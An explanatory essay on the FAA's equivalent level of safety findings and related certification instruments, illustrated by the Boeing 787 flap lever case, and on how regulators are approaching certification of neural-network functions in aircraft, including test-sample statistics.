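# The FAA's equivalent level of safety finding as a model for certifying AI

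## What the finding is and when it applies

An equivalent level of safety (ELOS) finding is a formal decision by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, to accept an aircraft, engine or propeller design that does not literally meet a safety rule. The FAA can do this when other factors make the design as safe as one that meets the rule. The same reasoning might work for artificial intelligence (AI), which often fits badly into rules written for conventional software and human operators. This is an analogy, however, and the FAA did not mention the finding in its 2024 AI roadmap.

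The legal authority is section 21.21(b)(1) of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which sets out when an applicant is entitled to a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design. The applicant submits the design, test reports and computations. The FAA must then find either that the product meets the applicable airworthiness requirements (those on fitness for safe flight) or that "any airworthiness provisions not complied with" are "compensated for by factors that ...". The quotations are from *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online text, as it stood on 16 June 2026.

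### What each element means

The provision not complied with has to be an airworthiness provision. The FAA must also find that the product meets the requirements on noise, fuel venting, emissions and fuel efficiency, and the equivalence clause does not extend to those. A manufacturer cannot offset a louder engine with a stronger wing. It would have to seek an exemption from the noise rules, and under the FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014) such an exemption brings an environmental assessment with it. (An issue paper is the document in which the FAA and an applicant record and settle a certification question on one project.)

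Compensating factors make up for the safety lost by not meeting the rule. The same FAA order describes them as imposed design changes, limitations or required equipment, so a limit on how pilots may use the aircraft can count, as can hardware.

To be found equivalent, a design must provide the level of safety that the unmet rule was meant to secure. It does not have to match the safest aircraft on the market. Section 21.21 does not quantify the required level, so the applicant and the FAA have to agree on what the rule protects against before anyone can argue that a design is equivalent.

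The ELOS clause does not mention cost. Section 21.27, which covers surplus military aircraft, is looser. It lets the FAA excuse strict compliance if the applicant's method provides "substantially the same level of airworthiness" and strict compliance would be a severe burden. The ELOS clause has neither the word "substantially" nor a burden test, so an applicant does not have to show hardship, and hardship does not excuse a design that falls short of an equivalent level of safety.

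For aircraft, paragraph (b)(2) also requires the FAA to find that no feature or characteristic makes the aircraft unsafe for the category in which the applicant wants it certified. This requirement applies even to a design that meets every rule. An applicant could therefore receive an equivalent safety finding for each of several departures from the rules and still be denied certification, for instance because two departures that are harmless alone combine to make the aircraft unsafe.

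### The certificate and the rules behind it

A type certificate covers a design. Separate approvals cover the factory and each individual aircraft. According to the FAA's *Type Certification* (2023), the order its staff follow when certifying designs, the certificate includes the product's operating limitations, the rules that apply to it, and the drawings and specifications that define it.

Those rules form the certification basis, which the FAA's plain-language guide *How it Works* (2026) calls "the rule set". The FAA establishes the basis early in the project, and the applicant agrees to it. For a new design, the application date normally fixes which version of each rule applies. After the agreement, the FAA imposes new policy only if it needs to address an unsafe condition that it has already required other projects to correct. Special conditions, exemptions and ELOS findings adjust the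 basis for one design, and the FAA lists every finding on the certificate or its data sheet.

A prescriptive rule fixes how a manufacturer must build or do something. An example is section 23.613 as it stood before the FAA rewrote part 23, its rules for small airplanes. It governed the strength figures that engineers use for materials. The FAA's *SEI list for 14 CFR Part 23 Airplanes, Airships, Gliders, Balloons Products* (2018, revised June 2025), a list of safety emphasis items, sets out the section's terms. The figure must rest on enough tests to give 99 percent probability with 95 percent confidence where a single path carries the load, or 90 percent probability with the same confidence where several paths share it. A manufacturer that takes its figures from a purchasing specification does not comply, however strong the finished part is, because nobody knows the statistical assurance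 behind such figures.

A performance-based rule sets a required result and leaves the method open. Section 21.4 does this for two-engine airplanes on extended operations, meaning routes far from a diversion airport. For airplanes approved for up to 180 minutes, the certificate holders must keep the worldwide rate of in-flight engine shutdowns, averaged over twelve months, at or below 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, or one in 50,000. The holders must issue service information to operators to keep the rate down, but they must work out for themselves which changes will do it.

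### Choosing the instrument

When a feature's approval is in doubt, a short run of questions shows which route the applicant should take.

When the existing rules contain no adequate or appropriate standard for a feature because it is novel or unusual, the FAA writes a special condition, an extra rule for that design. A feature's novelty depends on what technology the rule-writers foresaw. In the 1980s, when manufacturers used composite materials for the primary structure of small airplanes, the FAA needed special conditions. In 1993 it added suitable standards to part 23, and composites no longer qualified for special conditions. A special condition must establish a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules, neither higher nor lower. ELOS findings also require equivalence, but the FAA uses them to accept a departure from an existing rule, while it uses special conditions to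 fill a gap in the rules. For whole classes of aircraft without standards of their own, such as airships and gliders, section 21.17(b) lets the FAA assemble a full set of criteria.

If a rule covers the feature and the design can meet it literally, the applicant shows ordinary compliance. Where the method of compliance follows published FAA guidance, the project manager enters it in the compliance checklist and nobody has to write an issue paper.

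A means of compliance is the agreed method of showing that a design meets a rule, and the FAA can accept a new one through an issue paper. This is close to an ELOS finding, since the FAA also uses findings to document a method "different from what is stated in the rule". The distinction depends on the rule's wording. A new method is still compliance if the rule leaves the method open, but it is a departure if the rule names another method, even if the new method is better.

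If the design cannot meet the rule but something compensates, the applicant can request an ELOS finding, as with the flap lever of the Boeing 787, the worked case in the next section. If nothing compensates, the applicant must change the design or petition for an exemption, which is permission not to follow the rule. Under the FAA's *Guidelines for Submitting a Petition for Exemption*, a petitioner has to argue that the exemption would benefit the public as a whole, and that it would either not adversely affect safety or provide at least as much safety as the rule does. The petitioner's own savings do not count as a public benefit, though keeping flights available to passengers might. The FAA typically grants exemptions for two years.

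Some cases qualify for either an equivalent level of safety finding or an exemption, since equal safety is also a ground for an exemption. The FAA prefers the finding where possible because it is generally quicker than taking an exemption through rulemaking.

The FAA's Policy and Standards Division makes ELOS findings and issues special conditions. Older FAA documents refer to "directorates" in this role, but an FAA (2023) order replaced those references with references to the division.

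| Instrument | Legal basis | Who decides | Public comment | What must be shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary compliance | §§ 21.20, 21.21(b)(1) | FAA certification staff or authorized designees | No | The design meets the rule as written |
| New means of compliance | §§ 21.20, 21.21(b)(1); § 23.2010 for small airplanes under the rewritten rules | Certification staff with the Policy and Standards Division | Not in the issue paper process | The design meets the rule, and the new method can prove it |
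| ELOS finding | § 21.21(b)(1) | Policy and Standards Division | No | The design does not meet the rule literally, but compensating factors make it as safe |
| Special condition | §§ 21.16, 11.19 | Policy and Standards Division | Yes, usually before issue | Existing rules are inadequate for a novel or unusual feature; the new rule gives equivalent safety |
| Exemption | Part 11, including §§ 11.15 and 11.81 | FAA, on a petition sent through the Policy and Standards Division | Usually, unless the FAA has good reason not to delay | Public benefit, and either no adverse effect on safety or equal safety |

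Unlike special conditions and exemptions, an ELOS finding involves no public comment. US law does not oblige the FAA to consult on a rule for a single design, but under the eCFR's *General Rulemaking Procedures* it publishes proposed special conditions for comment. It may skip this step if consultation would significantly delay delivery of the aircraft, or if it has already consulted on a substantially identical text, but it then invites comment on the final version. For exemptions, it frequently allows 20 days for comment. With an ELOS finding, outsiders see only a memorandum giving the FAA's reasons, so they can check the argument, but the FAA does not ask for their objections before it decides. The safeguard is that the FAA always involves its own staff directly in ELOS decisions, although it delegates many routine findings to approved engineers outside the agency.

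### Why the finding needs a specific rule

An applicant can ask for an ELOS finding only if a rule sets a specific requirement to depart from. The old version of section 23.613 is a good candidate because anyone can see whether a strength figure has the required statistical backing, and engineers can work out what protection is lost if it does not. A rule that requires only that a structure be strong enough for its loads leaves little room for an ELOS finding. Any design that is strong enough already complies, whatever method the manufacturer used, and it is hard to see what could compensate for a design that is too weak, since it has missed the safety result itself.

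Whether an equivalent level of safety finding is possible depends more on how specific the rule is than on whether it is called performance-based. A design can narrowly miss a numerical limit in a performance-based rule, and the applicant could then argue that something else makes up the difference. But most opportunities for findings come from rules that dictate a method or a layout.

The history of part 23 supports this. In 2009 the FAA proposed new standards for light jets in *Certification of Turbojets*, citing the workload of processing exemptions, special conditions and ELOS findings under the old text. The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (amendment 64), published in December 2016 and effective in 2017, made a much broader change. It replaced the prescriptive design requirements for airplanes of up to 19 passenger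 seats and 19,000 pounds with performance-based standards. The required level of safety rose for loss of control and icing and otherwise stayed the same.

The FAA's list of safety emphasis items shows how amendment 64 reduces the need for ELOS findings. Under the older rules, an applicant may need a finding for the airspeed indicator markings in a digital cockpit, or for strength figures that lack the required statistics. Under amendment 64, the FAA directs applicants in both cases to an accepted means of compliance "in lieu of an ELOS finding". The amendment also reduces the need for special conditions. If an older rule proves inadequate for a novel design change, the applicant must use the amendment 64 rules, and the FAA will write a new special condition only if those are inadequate as well. ELOS findings remain available for projects whose certification basis still contains the older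 text.

Much of the technical detail moved into consensus standards from ASTM International, a standards body. The FAA reviews these standards and accepts them as means of compliance. The FAA explained in a Federal Register notice (2025) that some of them needed additional FAA provisions to satisfy the rules. The current list, the FAA's *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026), took effect on 18 November 2026. It includes several standards that the FAA accepted unchanged and others that it partly rewrote. For lightning protection, for example, the FAA substituted its own text, which covers functions whose loss would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Lightning must not adversely affect such a function, and the system must recover in a timely manner. The FAA also still accepts the old prescriptive rules, with some exceptions, as one way of meeting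 the new ones.

The rewrite reduced the need for ELOS findings, but the FAA still has to make the same kind of judgment. An engineer who wants to use strength figures of unknown reliability must still persuade the FAA that the structure will be safe. The engineer now has to show that the method is acceptable, rather than that the design compensates for a departure from the rule. This is simpler for a familiar airplane, because the accepted standards answer most questions in advance. They help much less with a novel design. The FAA intends its list of standards for traditional part 23 airplanes, and for anything else it must evaluate the standards again and may have to modify them.

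## How a case for equivalence is made and judged

Under the FAA's issue paper order, a manufacturer that wants an ELOS finding must submit a proposal with all the data FAA engineers need to judge it. The engineers then open an issue paper. The FAA created these papers because it used to handle certification questions through conversations and letters, and many disagreements emerged only late in a project.

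FAA staff normally write an issue paper in four stages: the issue and its background, the FAA's position, the applicant's position and a conclusion. For an ELOS request, the applicant's position comes before the FAA's, because the FAA has no view until someone proposes a departure from the rule. This lets the applicant frame the argument, and the FAA usually copies the applicant's written statement into the paper word for word. The FAA's reply must tell the applicant what it has to do "without dictating design".

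### Building the case

The FAA's two orders specify what the finished record must contain, so an applicant can use them as an outline.

1. Name the rule. The applicant cites the exact paragraph that the design does not meet.
2. State the rule's safety purpose, meaning the error or failure that it guards against.
3. Describe the departure. This covers what the design does and why it does not satisfy the wording.
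4. List the compensating factors.
5. Argue equivalence. The applicant shows how the factors achieve the rule's purpose. A list of good features is not enough.
6. Record the decision. The FAA's certification office drafts a memorandum while it writes the issue paper's conclusion, and recommends approval. The Policy and Standards Division reviews the memorandum and signs it.
7. Enter the finding in the certification basis. The division gives the memorandum a number, which the FAA lists on the type certificate data sheet.

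The division must sign before the FAA approves the design. Its staff also compare the issue paper with similar papers from other projects, so that two manufacturers with the same problem get the same answer. The issue paper may contain trade secrets, but the memorandum is public and must leave them out. The memorandum also records which features the finding depends on, because someone who modifies the aircraft years later could otherwise remove one without realizing it was a compensating feature.

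If the FAA and the applicant cannot agree, the applicant can request a formal meeting, but the FAA may write the conclusion on its own. Any further appeal must include new information or a new proposal. An applicant that does not meet the conclusion does not get approval. Congress has since required a more formal process. The FAA's *Order 8100.20* sets out how to resolve disputes by agreed milestones and gives certain people a right of appeal.

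### The Boeing 787 flap lever

Flaps are surfaces that extend from the wing to provide more lift at low speed. Pilots control them with a lever on the pedestal between their seats. For large airplanes, section 25.777(e) requires this lever to be on top of the pedestal, behind the throttles, on or to the right of the centerline, and at least ten inches behind the landing gear control. On the 787, Boeing placed the flap lever to the right of the throttles instead of behind them, and it turns on the same axis as the throttles.

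The FAA accepted this in September 2006 and gave its reasons in a memorandum, *Equivalent Level of Safety Finding on the Wing Flap Control Lever* (2006). The FAA had no published guidance on the rule's purpose, and the wording had hardly changed since an earlier set of regulations. It therefore inferred from the text that a standard layout was meant to make the controls convenient to use and to keep pilots from confusing them or moving them by accident. It assessed the 787 against a narrower version of this purpose, that crews should not inadvertently use the wrong control.

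The strongest evidence was service history. Seven earlier Boeing models, from the 707 to the 777, had the same or a similar arrangement. They had accumulated more than 480 million flight hours and 260 million flights, with no reported issues about lever positions. This makes frequent, serious confusion very unlikely. It is weaker evidence about minor slips, since a pilot who grabs the wrong lever and immediately corrects the mistake may never report it. The FAA also did not explain in the memorandum how the seven earlier models had satisfied the rule.

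Two physical features supported the history. The rule would allow a flap lever directly behind the throttles, with no sideways gap, as long as it was not on the left side of the pedestal. Boeing's lever is to the right of all the throttles, and the FAA accepted this sideways separation in place of the front-to-back separation in the rule. A pilot also has to lift the flap lever out of a notch before rotating it, whereas the throttles only rotate.

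Boeing also cited the 787's airspeed indicators, which show markers that move with the flap setting. These supplement the flap position display that the rules require and give the crew another cue if the flaps move unexpectedly. Unlike the separation and the notch, which help prevent a mistake, the markers help a crew notice one. The FAA presented this point as Boeing's position and left it out of its own explanation, which relied on the separation, the different motions, the service history and many pilots' familiarity with Boeing's layout.

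The case succeeded because its main factors addressed the same pilot error that the rule addresses. A more reliable flap motor would have made the airplane safer, but it would not have stopped a pilot from pulling the wrong lever.

### How much proof the FAA requires

Section 21.21 does not set a standard of proof. The FAA's certification order says only that the compensating factors "can be shown" to provide equivalent safety, so FAA engineers decide how much evidence is enough. In the flap lever memorandum, the FAA compared the design with others already in service. It cited no experiment with pilots and no estimate of how often they would confuse the levers.

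Engineers can sometimes turn equivalence into a test. The FAA's issue paper order includes a sample paper about titanium engine mounts. The mounts must be fireproof, which FAA rules define by comparison with steel. In the sample, the FAA requires them to survive a 2,000-degree flame for 15 minutes while carrying full flight loads for the first five minutes and lower loads after that, when the crew can be expected to have shut down the engine. The sample concerns a means of compliance, not an ELOS finding, but the applicant faces the same task of turning "as good as steel" into something measurable.

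The FAA's rules for commercial space launches are more explicit. Section 450.37, the FAA's *Equivalent level of safety* (2020), lets an applicant depart from a requirement only if it "clearly and convincingly demonstrates" that its alternative provides an equivalent level of safety. In US courts, "clear and convincing" is a higher standard than "more likely than not". The FAA's *Updates to Rulemaking and Waiver Procedures* (2018), which extended the equivalence option to more of the earlier space rules, explains that the applicant must give a technical rationale and that "equivalent" means approximately equal, as judged by qualitative or quantitative means. So the space rules demand a high degree of confidence but not exact equality. They also now apply more widely, as the FAA (2026) announced in March 2026 that all launch and reentry licensing would take place under part 450.

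Section 450.37 also excludes most of section 450.101, which contains the core safety criteria, such as limits on the risk to the public. An applicant can propose a different way of controlling a hazard but cannot exceed the risk limit and argue that something else compensates. Section 21.21 has no comparable list of excluded rules. Instead, it separately requires that no feature make the aircraft unsafe.

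| | Aircraft design, § 21.21(b)(1) | Space launch and reentry, § 450.37 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of proof | None stated; the FAA must find that compensating factors provide equivalent safety | The applicant must show equivalence "clearly and convincingly" |
| Rules outside its scope | Noise, fuel venting, emissions and fuel efficiency | Most of the core safety criteria in § 450.101 |

The difference in the standard of proof would probably not have mattered for the 787 flap lever, with its hundreds of millions of flight hours. It matters more for a new technology, where an argument can be plausible long before there is enough evidence to make it convincing.

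### From single findings to general policy

Under the FAA's order, an identical issue paper used on many projects is a sign that the policy is mature enough to publish as guidance. Later applicants then do not have to argue the same point from the beginning.

For large airplanes, the FAA has an intermediate step between a single finding and a new rule. An applicant can base an ELOS request, or in some cases a petition for exemption, on a draft rule from the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee (ARAC), which recommends rule changes to the FAA. ARAC had drafted rules to bring US and European requirements into line, and several manufacturers wanted to use them before the FAA had adopted them. In January 2001 the FAA set up a streamlined process for doing so, which it describes in *Use of Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee (ARAC) Recommended Rulemaking for Part 25*.

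The FAA's *List of Part 25 Rules with ARAC Recommendations* shows which rules qualify, including rules on flight controls, electrical systems and cargo compartments. The FAA does not accept every draft in full. The committee's proposal on flight controls would have excused manufacturers from evaluating jams just before landing. The FAA rejects that exclusion, so an applicant must evaluate those jams or show that they are extremely improbable. After a review of data on pilots' strength, the FAA also began requiring further justification for parts of the related draft guidance.

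High-altitude airports led the FAA to change its rules. Section 25.841 required the pressurization system to keep the cabin at the equivalent of 8,000 feet or lower. On the ground, however, the pressure inside has to match the pressure outside, or cabin crew may be unable to open the doors in an evacuation. At an airport above 8,000 feet, an airplane cannot meet both requirements. The FAA repeatedly found that designs provided equivalent safety if they kept the cabin's time above 8,000 feet short and the pilots used oxygen. According to the FAA's *High Elevation Airport Operations* (2023), the agency issued about four ELOS findings a year for these airports and two exemptions from a related rule on passenger oxygen masks. Each took the FAA 20 to 100 engineering hours, and the agency estimated that applicants spent about the same.

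The FAA proposed a general rule in April 2019 and issued the final version in June 2023. The agency estimated that the rule would save it and industry a combined $20,000 to $101,000 or so a year. The FAA fixed two problems raised in public comments. Two industry associations and Boeing pointed out that the proposal did not allow for pressurization failures at airports above 15,000 feet. The proposal would also have stopped crews from resetting the altitude at which oxygen masks drop until they had descended to 25,000 feet, which manufacturers said would add work at a busy point in the flight. Three health sciences students opposed the whole rule, arguing that the health risks outweighed the economic benefits, but the FAA concluded that the rule would not reduce safety.

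A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act* (H.R. 7553, 2026), would make such conversions routine by requiring the FAA to incorporate stable ELOS findings into its airworthiness standards through annual updates. It would also require the FAA to publish expected timelines for ELOS memoranda and other certification milestones. Inman, Fischer and colleagues at the law firm Holland & Knight report in *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (2026) that the House bill was still waiting for committee action on 3 August 2026. A Senate version, S. 3885, had passed its committee on 22 July with three votes against, but amendments had made the timelines non-binding. Annual updates would be much faster than the process for the high-altitude rule, which took more than four years from proposal to publication.

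### Where the process can go wrong

An equivalence argument can fail if it misreads the rule's purpose. In the flap lever case, the FAA first included standardization in the purpose but then judged the design only on whether pilots might use the wrong control. Standardization matters most to pilots who switch between manufacturers, but the FAA's point about familiarity applies only to pilots who have already flown Boeing airplanes. The FAA's other reasons partly answer this objection, because the separation and the notch protect any pilot. An applicant can reduce the risk of misreading a rule by listing its plausible purposes and addressing each one.

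Compensating factors can also fail together. Boeing's extra cue on the airspeed indicators and the required flap display both depend on the flap position, so one false reading of that position might make both wrong. The FAA did not rely on these displays in its explanation, so its finding would still hold without them.

The same concern arose over high-altitude airports, where some systems automatically raise the altitude at which a cabin pressure warning sounds. The FAA proposed an additional alert in case the automatic change failed. Manufacturers replied that existing rules already covered this, and the FAA agreed because section 25.1309 requires a hazard analysis that includes system failures. That answer is sound only if the analysis covers single faults that would disable several protections at once.

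Another danger is that small departures add up, especially when they affect the same hazard. The 787 departs from the rules in more than one place. The FAA's *Equivalent Level of Safety Finding for Escape Slide Inflation Times* (2005) covers its evacuation slides, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has examined a flap surface on the front of the wing that lacks the travel stops EASA's rules require. If ten departures each raised the risk from a separate hazard by 5 percent, the total risk from those ten hazards would also rise by 5 percent. By contrast, a slower slide and a narrower aisle would both use up time in the same evacuation. The FAA's safeguard is its separate check for unsafe features. Because each memorandum addresses its own rule, someone has to look for these interactions deliberately.

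Finally, the regulator may come under pressure to agree, because a late refusal is expensive. A manufacturer that builds a design before the FAA has settled the finding may have to redesign and retest it. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether such pressure had influenced a decision, because the FAA generally withholds unfinished issue papers and replaces a side's old statement when its position changes significantly. Staff note where to find the original, and the FAA says replacing the statement avoids confusion.

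The FAA has some protection against this pressure. In its certification order, it instructs staff not to promise a fixed certification date, and it can close an issue paper without the applicant's agreement. EASA's process also includes outside scrutiny, which the FAA's lacks. EASA says it must submit important equivalent safety findings to a panel of experts and to at least three weeks of public consultation, unless it has already agreed and published them.

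## Certifying AI functions in aircraft

To justify conventional software, aviation engineers start from what the aircraft must do, derive requirements for each system and each piece of software, and trace the code back to those requirements. A reviewer can then find the requirement behind any line of code.

A neural network breaks this chain. It is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, often thousands or more, which a computer sets by working through examples. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, explains that a designer cannot derive the weights from higher-level requirements or trace them back. Engineers can still write a requirement for the network as a whole and test whether the network meets it, but they cannot tell which weights do which part of the job or whether some of them produce behavior that nobody asked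 for.

Structural coverage, a standard check on testing, also stops working for neural networks. Engineers measure the share of a program that their tests have exercised because code that no test reaches may do something unplanned. But every input to a neural network exercises all its neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100 percent coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

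### How the FAA and EASA are responding

The FAA separates its rules from the methods of showing compliance with them. Its rules for aircraft systems require equipment to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard, regardless of how it is built. The FAA applied these performance-based rules when software first entered aircraft designs, and it expects them to be adequate for learned AI, its term for a model that stays fixed in use. But it considers its compliance guidance for software and complex electronics inadequate for such models, and its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assuring their safety "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

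The FAA is filling the gap one project at a time. It works out criteria with each applicant in an issue paper, and it expects to record the results in special conditions for later projects. This is in slight tension with its confidence in the existing rules, since it may write a special condition only where those rules are inadequate. Presumably it expects the rules to cover all but a few unusual functions.

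The FAA gives lower priority to learning AI, which keeps changing in use. A manufacturer of learned AI can collect flight data and train a better version, but each new version needs its own safety assurance. Nobody can qualify each version of a learning AI, so the applicant would have to assure the learning process instead. The FAA regards this as a research topic and suggests it may need new rules, for instance on recurrent certification.

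In the roadmap, the FAA planned two draft policy documents on AI for the end of 2024 and position papers on particular uses for early 2026. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no draft certification policy on 28 September 2026. The FAA may still have issued the AI papers, since it keeps final policy in a separate database.

EASA began by setting out general objectives in concept papers and, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), was already applying them to certification projects through special conditions. It sorts AI into three levels: systems that assist people, systems that work with them as a team, and advanced automation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025, covering the first two levels. Comments closed in March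 2026, and in September EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the framework to individual parts of aviation. In June 2026, EASA extended its concept paper to advanced automation and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

Both regulators want an industry standard. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are jointly writing one, called ARP6983/ED-324. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation to the FAA, reports that a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments and gives June 2026 as the publication target. They missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

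The first edition will cover only fixed models trained on labeled examples, and only at design assurance levels (DALs) no higher than C. A DAL is a grade from A to E that sets how rigorously engineers must develop a component, based on the harm its failure could cause. Level A is for catastrophic failures, and level D is for minor ones.

The FAA may not be satisfied with the draft even after it is published. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency objects to the draft's emphasis on the development process and wants more evidence about the finished model. For example, it expects applicants to set requirements for the model's expected error, for how much its output shifts when an input changes slightly, and for how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

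### The Collins cruise-level adviser

Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, has already taken a neural network through the FAA's process. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot, using a compact network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing power.

Collins chose the function because little could go wrong. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, and the function is classified at DAL D. Kyle Ford, a Collins engineer, told a conference panel that the company was testing the certification path rather than trying to develop a new capability. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) quotes Ford as saying that Collins worked directly with the FAA for over a year. Engineers froze the network after training, so the same input always gives the same output.

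Collins opened the process with a white paper containing three kinds of evidence:

- **Design and use:** the network's architecture, its purpose and the conditions in which it would operate.
- **Training:** where the data came from, how engineers selected and prepared them, and which tools and settings they used.
- **Performance:** test results on the network's accuracy, reliability and compliance with the criteria for the advisory function.

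The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could show compliance, and recorded the agreement in issue paper SP06883WI-Q. The issue paper applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. Being one component of a larger software system did not reduce the assurance required of the network at its level.

Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly the company's own account, and it describes the types of evidence without giving the test results. The function was also unusually easy to check, because engineers could presumably run the original algorithm on as many flights as they liked and compare the answers. A network that recognizes obstacles in camera images has no original algorithm to compare against, so people have to establish the right answer for each image.

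The FAA did not need an ELOS finding because Collins did not ask to deviate from a rule. The conventional software standard, DO-178C, is a means of compliance that the FAA accepts in its guidance. An applicant who replaces part of it with different evidence still has to satisfy the same airworthiness rules. Technical standard orders have a separate equivalence clause, section 21.618, for equipment that deviates from a required performance standard. However, Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an agreed means of compliance and mention no deviation.

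Later applicants are at a disadvantage because the FAA doesn't publish a memorandum of its reasons for these agreements, as it would for an ELOS finding. The FAA's planned position papers would help by turning several such agreements into general policy. The certification bill before the U.S. Congress would also require the FAA to publish a plan for improving the issue paper process and creating stable policy.

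### Where an ELOS finding could come in

The best candidates for an equivalent level of safety finding are prescriptive rules that assume a pilot is there to see or act. For large airplanes, section 25.773 requires the cockpit to give pilots a clear and undistorted view, and section 25.1329 requires controls that let each pilot disconnect the autopilot quickly.

Suppose a manufacturer wanted a smaller windshield and proposed cameras with a neural network that detects obstacles. The reduced view would depart from the rule, and the network would be a compensating factor. The manufacturer would have to show that the network restores the safety lost with the reduced view.

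This task is harder than the one Collins faced. A windshield lets pilots see other aircraft and the runway, but also smoke, birds or a fuel truck in the wrong place. A network trained to find aircraft and runways would replace only part of that view. The applicant would need to list what pilots use the view for and cover each use with the network, the cameras or a limit on how the airplane may fly.

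ELOS findings do not cover some rules about pilots. The duty to "see and avoid" other aircraft, in section 91.113, is an operating rule and not an airworthiness provision, so a manufacturer could not use an ELOS finding to replace the pilot's lookout with a detection system. The operator would need separate permission. An aircraft with no pilot would depart from so many rules that the FAA would probably do better to write a set of criteria for it than to make dozens of separate findings.

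### Arguing from overarching properties

Whichever instrument the applicant uses, someone still has to argue that the network is safe without tracing its weights. The FAA, NASA and industry have been developing a framework for this called the Overarching Properties. An applicant argues that a product has three properties:

- **Intent:** the written description of what the product should do correctly and completely captures what people want from it.
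- **Correctness:** the product does what the description says, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable impact.

The framework does not specify what type of evidence an applicant must provide, so the applicant does not have to follow the usual software process. The FAA is considering the framework as an alternative means of compliance.

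*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a hypothetical system that keeps an airplane's nose aligned with the runway's centerline after touchdown. Because failure could be catastrophic, the researchers assumed DAL A, the strictest development assurance level. The FAA sponsored the study, but it does not represent FAA policy.

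The design has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own unit, where a filter rejects unusual images and a neural network estimates the airplane's sideways position and heading. The flight management system compares the three results and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

To show intent, the researchers argue that the requirements and the training data match the conditions in which the airplane will land. To show correctness, they require tests on data that the developers have not used. Innocuity is the hardest to show, because nobody can identify the parts of a network that the requirements do not call for. The researchers instead list the ways the network could contribute to a hazard and write a requirement to address each one. Some of these requirements apply to other equipment. For example, the flight management system must announce a failure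 if all three units disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

This structure is sensible, but the example shows how much still depends on the evidence. It uses an existing network trained on about 179,000 simulated images of one runway, all from a camera on the right wing. On test images, the network's mean squared error was four to six times as large at night as in the other conditions. Those data could not support a claim about runways in general, or about the other two cameras.

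Comparing the units can also miss errors. If all three contain networks with the same training, they may make the same mistake and agree, so no alarm sounds. Even when the alarm works, it isn't enough on its own. The researchers classify the loss of steering data as catastrophic, just like misleading data, so the airplane needs a pilot or another system that can take over, and one of their two scenarios has no pilot.

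Paul and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove that a list of failure conditions is complete. They also leave open how to quantify a network's probability of failure and how to test whether a dataset represents complex conditions. An applicant for a real DAL A approval would have to answer those questions.

### Equal requirements and unequal evidence

The Aerospace Industries Association, a US trade body, argues in *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* that systems performing equivalent functions should face the same safety requirements, whatever technology they use. It wants regulators to assess the whole system rather than the model, and to add new rules only where they find a gap.

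EASA has been more restrictive. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA would initially reject applications with AI components at DAL A or B, and would accept only models that learn from labeled examples before entering service. An applicant cannot avoid these limits by arguing that a network is a small part of a larger system.

The association has a good case on the level of safety. A hazard is no worse because a neural network caused it, and a stricter target for AI could keep out a system that is safer than the one in use. But EASA's limit is mainly about evidence. Two systems can face the same target when only one has accepted methods, developed over decades, for showing that it meets the target. The committee writing the industry standard, which includes manufacturers as well as regulators, has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B either.

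It is also unclear what "the same requirements" would mean in practice. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that regulators do not ask for a failure probability for conventional software, but rely on the rigor of its development. Pai expects them to ask for both rigor and numerical targets where a component uses machine learning. A manufacturer could object to the extra burden, but the regulator could answer that the targets are needed to make up for the neural network's lack of traceability.

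Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi toward a no-entry sign. A failure to warn is classed as minor, with a permitted rate of one per 1,000 flight hours. Pai divides this rate among the possible causes, allows for two signs per flight, and derives a target of two failures in 10,000 flights for the machine-learning component. Showing by testing alone that the component meets this target, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 15,000 flights without a failure, even though the function is only a backup to the pilot's eyes.

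### How many trials equivalence takes

Suppose a design that complies with a rule misses one hazard in 1,000, and an applicant wants to replace it with a neural network. The applicant tests the network on hazards and hopes it misses none.

If the network's true miss rate were exactly one in 1,000, the probability of no misses in *n* independent trials would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls below 5 percent at *n* = 2,995. After 2,995 trials without a miss, the applicant can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the network is at least as good as the compliant design.

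The network has to be much better than the target to have a reasonable chance of passing. A network that misses one hazard in 10,000 would fail this test about a quarter of the time. The applicant can allow for one miss by planning a longer test of roughly 4,700 trials from the start. Repeating a failed test until the network passes would make the confidence figure meaningless.

The trials also have to be independent and representative. Twelve video frames of the same obstacle are not twelve independent trials, since whatever hides it in one frame probably hides it in the next. Even a thousand trials in clear weather provide little evidence of how the function performs in fog.

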